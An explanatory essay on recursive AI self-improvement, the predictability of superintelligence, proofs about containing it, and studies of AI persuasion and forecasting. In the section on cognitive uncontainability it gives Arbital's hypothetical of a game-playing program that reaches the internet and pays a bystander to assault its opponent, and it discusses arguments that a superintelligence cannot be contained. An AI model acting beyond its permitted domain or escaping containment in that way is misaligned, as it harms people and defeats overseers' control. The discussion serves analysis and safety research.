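Hardware wouldn't stay fixed for long if AI made a lot of money. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two more feedback loops. Progress in one field can make research in others more productive, as when better software helps people design chips. Higher economic output can also pay for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors led to a singularity,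 or unlimited growth in a finite time, within six years.

Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. That condition is hard to meet, because companies need years to build chip factories and power stations. Politics can also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The economic loop could therefore relieve a shortage of computing power, but probably much more slowly than software can improve.

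### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is extraordinary and that its supporters haven't provided strong enough evidence for it. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

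The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced around five doublings of density, which puts $r$ at around 5, far above the level at which growth in the model speeds up. Chip research never exploded because chips couldn't do it, so the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies hired them. AI software may have much lower returns than chips did, but ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion.

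Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger. If any essential part of research can't go faster, it will eventually limit everything else. The evidence about experiments is too poor to rule this out.

He also argues that physical limits will slow the growth of computing power. AI could keep improving AI software on existing hardware for some time, but it would eventually run out of improvements to make. Chalmers accepts that intelligence may have an upper limit, but sees no reason to think the limit is close to human level.

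Thorstad's remaining objection is that performance often grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement. The same is true of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that the index score rises by about 4.5 points each time computing power doubles.

But steady improvement can add up to a lot. If better software counts the same as more computing power, ten doublings in efficiency would add about 45 points, much more than the 16 points separating Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In the model, ten doublings take about three years at $r = 1.2$.

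Thorstad's objections make a sudden explosion less likely, but larger models, new methods and large groups of AI agents could still produce superintelligence more slowly.

### How much of the work AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, which means that it does large pieces under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

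凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broader and narrower categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were.

Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own AI to rate its own AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method.

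The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

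Other company figures show rapid change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. They also cite the company's report that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase is hard to interpret because more code doesn't always mean more progress.

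In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. It also judged that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR later estimated a twofold speed-up, which is compatible with Anthropic's conclusions because AI can help researchers considerably without being able to replace them.

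### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

The loop has three links. Better AI increases research effort, more effort makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of each link and multiply the three numbers. If the result is above 1, progress speeds up by itself.

They set the second link at 1, their estimate of $r$, and calculate the third from index scores, which leaves the first to be determined. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would need to become at least 15% more productive when it switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

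To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Around the time of the earlier model, studies found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic staff surveyed by the company in 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

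The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation with those numbers gives 2% to 4% per point, far below the threshold.

The loop may also be closer to sustaining itself. The threshold depends on $r$. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year and $r$ is about 2, each point has to add only about 7%, less than the 9% estimate. And 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest points could add more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation gives some evidence against a self-sustaining loop before mid-2026, but it can't show how far away one is.

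A feedback loop could also start and then stop. AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. But a program that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double its speed, however good the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part holds it back. Progress might also be fast in coding and mathematics without spreading to work that is harder to check.

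Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a different model. He calculates a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

In his basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore not proof of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop could exist for some time before anyone noticed it. The time it takes to develop each generation limits how fast the loop can run. With a reproduction number of 2 and a new generation every six months, the effects of an improvement could double at most once every six months. The reproduction number can also fall back below 1 as the remaining problems get harder.

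### Two papers that AI agents couldn't write

In most tests of AI research ability, the AI tries to improve a score on a fixed measure. A researcher also has to decide which ideas are worth testing and when to give up on one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills with help from researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

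One question was how to control the personas of language models, the humanlike characters they learn to produce. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is being given a different kind of data than before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

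They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The engineering was not the problem, since the agents fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, with people helping only with practical matters such as login details and a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis's team had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original authors.

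The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too quickly, and ended up writing papers about what didn't work. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of the $3,000. An AI reviewer they could consult never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents kept adding caveats to their papers when they should have started again.

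Kirgis and colleagues then gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The model made many of the same mistakes, although it managed its budget differently and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some members of the core team were also known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclosed. These biases might have affected the exact scores, but they probably don't explain such clear rejections. More importantly, the test didn't include the strongest models. Anthropic had restricted Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

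Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI progress may not depend on this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined tasks, agents with strong engineering skills could speed it up a great deal even if their judgement doesn't improve.

Developers may also be able to train better judgement. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, their scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The AI reviewer in this test was right to reject both of the agents' papers, but since neither was good, the test doesn't show whether it can recognise good research.

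## Predicting what a more capable agent will do

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down and told him that no one could write it. An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but to show what the genius does, the author has to think of it first. Vinge came to believe that forecasters would have the same problem if machines ever became more intelligent than people.

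The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that we couldn't predict everything such a machine would do, but he thinks we could still know something about it. He points out that we can sometimes predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it.

### Knowing the result without the moves

A club player can't predict every move Deep Blue will make. If she could, she could play those moves in her own games and would be as strong as Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position. They couldn't build a machine that played better chess than they did and also predict all its moves.

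They could still expect it to win. Chess players put numbers on such expectations with Elo ratings, which they calculate from past results. If one player's rating is $d$ points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

At a gap of 800 points, $10^{d/400}$ is 100, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

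| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Under the Elo rating formula, a player rated 1,800 should take about one point from a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2,600. The formula uses no information about moves. In the middle of a game each side often has 30 or more legal moves, so the weaker player may have little idea which one the grandmaster will play next and still be almost certain of losing.

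Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for cases where we cannot predict a more capable agent's actions but can predict that it will succeed.

He uses an imaginary opponent to show that confidence in the result doesn't come from beliefs about individual moves. In every position, the club player writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each possible move. A second machine then picks its moves at random, using her probabilities. In any given position, she has the same expectations about both machines' next moves, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat the random machine. She should also take a strange move by Deep Blue as a sign that she has probably missed something, but the same move by the random machine as a probable blunder.

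Knowing which side is more capable and what it wants isn't always enough to predict the result. The two sides also have to start on roughly equal terms. If Deep Blue began a chess game without its queen and rooks, you could no longer predict the winner from the players' ratings.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy formalized Vinge's observation in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals.

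His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof applies only to people who predict without help. An engineer with a second Deep Blue can use it to predict the first one's moves without being any better at chess. However, a copy needs about as much computing power as the original, and its predictions are reliable only if it receives the same input. Nobody can supply in advance everything a system will encounter in the outside world.

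The proof also shows only that people can't predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. Its conclusion would be true even if people failed to predict just one decision a year. A person doesn't need to be superintelligent to predict that a superintelligence will answer "4" when a user sincerely asks it for the sum of 2 and 2.

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he reviews several things people might be able to foresee. Bostrom, for example, expected that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing superintelligences would behave in some ways like the rational agents of economics. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple simulated systems whose exact behaviour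 can be found only by running them step by step. They found that such systems can still be predictable when described more coarsely, without the small details.

Safety depends on what an AI's actions result in, and someone can rule out a result without predicting every step. For example, we can know that a chess program on an isolated computer won't empty a bank account, even though we can't predict its moves. Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability therefore doesn't establish his conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible.

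Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar distinction in an essay on what they call the prediction problem. They say developers need to predict whether an AI system's behaviour will tend to produce acceptable outcomes, but not every output. Knowing the system's goal would help a great deal, but developers can't be sure which goal it learned in training.

### What the halting problem rules out

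Another limit, from computer science, applies to every predictor, however intelligent. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

To see why, suppose someone had written a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

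*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. It describes a program that runs another program and then harms people if and only if that other program stops. A method that could tell whether any given program will harm people could therefore also tell whether any given program will stop, which is the halting problem and is impossible to solve.

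Rice's theorem extends this limit to almost everything people might want to know about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general test could even determine whether a program is superintelligent.

But these theorems are about methods that have to work for every possible program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a calculator. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers routinely build reliable calculators. They only need to check the program they are building, and they can choose a design that is easy to check.

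Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs correct, such as those that schedule trains. They don't think this could work for a superintelligence, which would have to be able to run any program and respond to the whole state of the world. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing Sevilla and Burden, reply that the impossibility proof applies only if the system's harmful behaviour depends on running arbitrary programs. They still think that it is a serious problem that highly intelligent systems will probably be able to run any program, and that developers should have to show that such a system is safe.

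Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very small programs that do as much as possible before stopping. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 others of that size that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 volunteers in the online Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and proved that no five-state program that stops runs for longer. They found proofs that worked for particular programs or groups of them, not a general method. But one program with six states runs for more than $10^{36,534}$ steps, far too many for anyone to run it to the end. An AI model is vastly larger than either program. Whether anyone can prove useful things about it depends on how its developers build it, and the halting problem doesn't settle that.

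Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also make their own argument about individual systems. They say that no intelligent agent can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If there were a simple method for predicting whether an AI would behave safely, the AI could use it on itself and learn the outcome of its thinking in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist.

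Their first premise is plausible for close decisions but not for all decisions. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille may not know which they will have until they think about it, but they can be sure beforehand that they won't poison the other guests. An agent with a method that predicted only that kind of thing would still have to do nearly all of its thinking. The argument also assumes that the method is simpler than the AI, so it doesn't apply to predictions made by another system of equal or greater power.

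### Noughts and crosses, and the air conditioner

We can predict that a stronger agent will win without knowing how. But anyone who wants to stop it has to think of the ways it might try. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on the AI safety wiki Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" if an observer can't hold all its possible strategies in mind.

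There are at most 362,880 ways to fill the board in noughts and crosses, and many of those games end early or are mirror images of each other. Anyone who learns the basic strategy can force a draw, even against a superintelligence. Extra intelligence makes no difference at that point, so Yampolskiy's suggestion that an agent's power to surprise us is roughly proportional to how much smarter it is than we are can't be true in a game this simple.

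In a "rich" domain, more thinking keeps leading to better options. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* explains that a problem can fail to be rich because it is too easy, like noughts and crosses, or too hard in the way that guessing a long random password is. Every wrong guess looks equally bad, so there are no clues to follow, and a superintelligence might do no better than a person. Most practical problems are somewhere in between. Engineers can nearly always improve a design a little, and Arbital counts human psychology as rich too.

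Even in a simple game, an opponent who has worked out every move on the board may fail to predict what a program will do, because the program may be able to act outside the game. Arbital gives the example of a program that loses its advantage at noughts and crosses, then gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

Sometimes an observer wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even after seeing it. Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability and explains it with an air conditioner. People in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces. A drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them. The machine works because a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it again when compression turns it back into a liquid, and they didn't know enough about this to see why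 the design would cool anything. More careful thought about the drawing wouldn't have helped much, because what they lacked was knowledge of how the world works. (Whether they could have followed an explanation is a separate question.)

How often a more capable agent would surprise us depends on how much we still don't know. Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. People in the 10th century could not have guessed what people in the 20th would be able to do, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to have found all the important laws of nature. On the other hand, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by mixing non-radioactive chemicals. We should therefore expect fewer surprises in chemistry than in psychology, where much less is settled.

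In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Almost no expert would have considered AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. The program's own estimate was that a human would choose it about once in 10,000 times. Commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, and Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won that game and went on to win the match 4–1.

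Move 37 was a relatively mild surprise, because everybody watching knew the rules of Go and professionals could later study the move and see what it achieved. AlphaGo also failed to predict Lee at times. In the fourth game, he won after playing a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely as Move 37.

The match is also a warning about Vingean uncertainty. Lee expected to win 5–0 or 4–1 because he misjudged AlphaGo's strength, even though he knew its goal and the rules. Elo ratings can predict results because players have long records. Nobody will have such a record for the first system that is much more capable than people at most things.

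### What intelligence can't get round

Some limits apply to every agent. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" for several reasons. No signal travels faster than light, and computation takes energy. Building things takes time and materials, and so do many experiments. A superintelligence would also lack information, just as the best detective can't identify a burglar who left no trace.

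Many problems are computationally hard, meaning that the work needed for an exact answer seems to grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, this often matters less than one might expect, because approximate answers can be very good. A courier visiting 60 towns has roughly $7 \times 10^{79}$ possible round trips, yet ordinary software can find one close to the shortest within seconds.

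Chaos is a more stubborn obstacle. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they ruin the forecast. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this with an object whose position each second depends only on its position the second before:

$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9$$

The rule is simple and involves no chance. Someone who measures the starting position to within one angstrom, about the width of an atom, can predict the object's position for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends this to only 74 seconds. Each tenfold gain in precision adds about four seconds, because the error keeps multiplying at the same average rate. Even at the Planck length, which the paper treats as the smallest distance anyone could ever measure, the forecast would last only 3.14 times as long as at one angstrom. For the same reason, some weather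 researchers think local forecasts will never be reliable beyond 15 or 16 days, however much data and computing power forecasters use.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. That conclusion is much too strong, because an agent can often get the result it wants without predicting the events that could affect it. A sailor doesn't know when the next gust will come but can adjust the sails when it does. Someone who needs a dry venue in a month can't forecast the weather but can hire a hall.

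The paper also uses chess as evidence of diminishing returns. When the chess program Stockfish examined about a billion positions, it was no more likely to choose the best move than when it examined eight million. But that experiment tested only the effect of more searching by the same program. AlphaZero used a different method and beat Stockfish convincingly, as the paper mentions. Small advantages can also add up. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move than its opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

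Physical limits allow some firm predictions, such as that a superintelligence won't send messages faster than light. But Genewein and colleagues warn that we can't easily work out from the known limits whether it could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained people are already close to the best possible performance in some important fields, because many real-world outcomes depend partly on chance that no amount of intelligence can remove. They accept that this is not true of chess, where machines are far better than people.

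They gave two examples. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a superintelligence would have fewer ways to surprise us, because it could not see much further ahead or talk people into much more than a skilled human can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, treats both predictions as already wrong or soon to be.

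#### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

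The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
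| Canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back and gave 43 of them eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their results barely improved, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

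The AI's main advantage was speed. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, people changed their minds more when they heard more claims, and the total number of claims predicted this change better than the number of accurate claims.

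So text can be more persuasive than what people write, but the AI won by making more arguments, not by making ones that no human could have thought of. In Bostrom's terms, it was superior in speed, not quality, and any debater could have understood its strategy.

In another experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. But giving part of a small bonus to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested.

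Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the changes last. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and an AI might not do as well against a friend or a family doctor.

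#### Forecasting

AI has caught up quickly in forecasting. In February the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth.

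Here too, AI benefits from doing far more work in the time available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The author used to think AI's weaker judgement would hold it back. He now believes human forecasters often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis.

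He also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, because they are not strict head-to-head tests. One win in a field of hundreds involves some luck, and the Forecasting Research Institute found only parity, which is compatible with what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They had in mind teams of trained people with automated tools, which none of these results tested. They also doubt there is much point in comparing AI with people who don't use it, since the best human forecasters already use AI for research.

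The next few years should show whether people were close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. If AI forecasts become much more accurate than superforecasters' forecasts, people were not close to it. If AI levels off at about the same accuracy as superforecasters, chance probably accounts for most of the remaining error. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues suggests caution about declaring a limit too early. It found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, so regular forecasters were well short of what was possible.

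Most of these questions ask only whether something will happen. To choose between policies, people need to know what each one would do, such as how cutting a police budget would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that it had probably improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test.

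## Whether a human mind could understand a greater one

People in the 11th century had brains much like ours, so a patient teacher could probably have explained an air conditioner to them, starting with why wet skin feels cold in the wind. A superintelligence might be able to teach us its ideas in the same way, or some of them might be beyond us however good the teacher was, as algebra is beyond a cat.

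Philosophers argued about this long before AI made it a practical matter. Some think human minds have permanent limits, and others think we can understand anything that makes sense.

### Rats in a prime-number maze

Rats are good at mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky points out that no amount of practice will teach a rat to master a maze in which it has to turn right at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on, because rats can't form the concept of a prime number.

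In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we can at least approach with the concepts we have, from mysteries, which stay as obscure as when someone first raised them. He expects some questions to remain mysteries for biological reasons. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also stop it from growing wings. Similarly, Chomsky thinks children learn language quickly because their brains rule out most possible grammars from the start. If our ability to invent scientific theories works the same way, the built-in preferences that lead us to some theories will keep us from ever thinking of others.

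This makes it plausible that we have limits somewhere, but it doesn't help us find them. People wondered for thousands of years why children resemble their parents, then worked out most of the answer in about a century.

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are "cognitively closed" to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. He means that our ways of forming concepts can never lead us to grasp it, though another type of mind might find it simple. We observe our experiences through introspection and the brain through our senses, but neither shows us what links the two. We could try to infer the link, as physicists infer particles they can't see, but McGinn thinks that inferences from what we see in the brain only lead to more things of the same physical kind.

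The step about inference is the weakest. Physicists started from ordinary observations and ended up with curved spacetime and quantum states, which aren't much like anything we can see. The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised another objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A monkey can't understand electrons, but it isn't puzzled by them, because it can't understand the question. We do understand questions about our own minds, so perhaps we could understand the answers. But people who understand a question can't always understand its answer. Most people can understand what Fermat's last theorem claims, though very few will ever follow the proof.

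In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagines a species whose members all have the mental age of a nine-year-old for life. Unlike animals, they have a language like ours, which we could translate, but they could never understand Gödel's theorem or general relativity. Both would be just as true if no cleverer species existed to know them. Nagel then supposes that other beings are as far beyond us as we are beyond this species. There might be truths that only those beings could grasp, or truths that no one ever will.

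Nagel shows only that this is possible, though it is hard to see what could rule it out.

### What could ants ask of us?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a more extreme comparison to ask what such a gap would mean for goals. He supposes that ants could somehow make humans do what ants want, as ants themselves would understand it, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of the humans who might result.

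In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, both much better than ants could. But they study nothing else, so when a disease starts to kill the colonies they have no idea what to do. In the second case, humans can act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near anthills, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and no one could explain to them afterwards what an anteater farm is.

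Several memoirs describe restrictions meant to prevent such surprises. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but they can't explain a fungus. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug. In another memoir, humans treat the anthill as sacred but may change everything else. They spread across the galaxy to protect the ants of one planet, but the ants can never leave because leaving would mean altering their anthills.

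In the last memoir, a council decides what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It concludes that some would like to travel close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop at high speed. Not everyone on the council agrees, and no ant can settle the matter. Conitzer doubts that there is a right answer, because an ant that understood the choice would no longer be much like an ant.

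If the gap were that large, people could either limit an AI to actions they understand and lose most of what it could do for them, or let it go further and be unable to tell whether it was doing what they wanted. Knowing the name of an AI's final goal would also tell us less than we might hope. The ants could correctly believe that humans aim to protect ants and still have no idea that this includes antifungal drugs, or ants in spaceships. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted people to flourish might be equally wrong about what it would count as flourishing.

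But Conitzer assumes the gap and doesn't try to prove it. He considers the possibility that AI doesn't have much further to go, and that a superintelligence would understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still take a useful part in decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He finds this hard to believe, partly because humans appeared so recently that it would be odd if we were already near the top of possible intelligence. He also thinks quantum physics may be near the limit of human comprehension, since physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of it after a century. But they use it to make extremely accurate predictions, so they plainly understand a good deal of it. Humans also have a better chance than ants of understanding a greater mind, because we can ask questions and learn new words.

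### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding has no permanent limits. He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. People guess at explanations, criticise them and keep the better ones, and he thinks this process never has to stop. He compares believing that we could never explain some part of the world to believing in the supernatural.

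Part of Deutsch's case comes from computing. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do everything this machine does. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could therefore work through every step of its thinking by hand. Deutsch concludes that other minds could exceed ours only in speed and memory, and that we can use computers to increase both.

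The argument from computing shows that we could carry out any program, but not that we could understand it. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference in 1980 with a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese. People outside the room get sensible replies, but the man doesn't know what the replies mean. Similarly, the chip in a washing machine understands nothing, yet it can run any program if someone gives it enough memory.

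So Deutsch's argument also requires that people can find explanations much shorter than the computation. People have done this many times, which is the best evidence for his view. But we would expect many successes even if some things were beyond our understanding, because we wouldn't notice explanations that no human could think of. In other cases there may be no short explanation to find, as with some of Deep Blue's moves. Deutsch could reply that the machine has no explanation in those cases either, but it would still act on the result of its calculation.

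It is also hard to say who counts as a universal explainer. Many intelligent adults study quantum mechanics and never understand it. Deutsch may be right that everyone is a universal explainer if all of them could succeed with enough time. But if some never could, then the ability comes in degrees, and there might be degrees above the cleverest human.

### The yawl and the ketch

The philosopher Donald Davidson came to a similar conclusion by thinking about language. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he asked what it would mean for another creature to have concepts completely different from ours. He proposed that its concepts would be completely different only if we couldn't translate its language into ours.

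For such a language to describe the world in a rival way, its speakers' beliefs would have to be mostly true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks we can't make sense of this combination. Because we can translate the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß", we know that it is true if snow is white. Without the translation, we would have no idea what we were claiming when we called the sentence true. He adds that if we could find no way to interpret a creature's noises, we would have no good reason to think they were a language.

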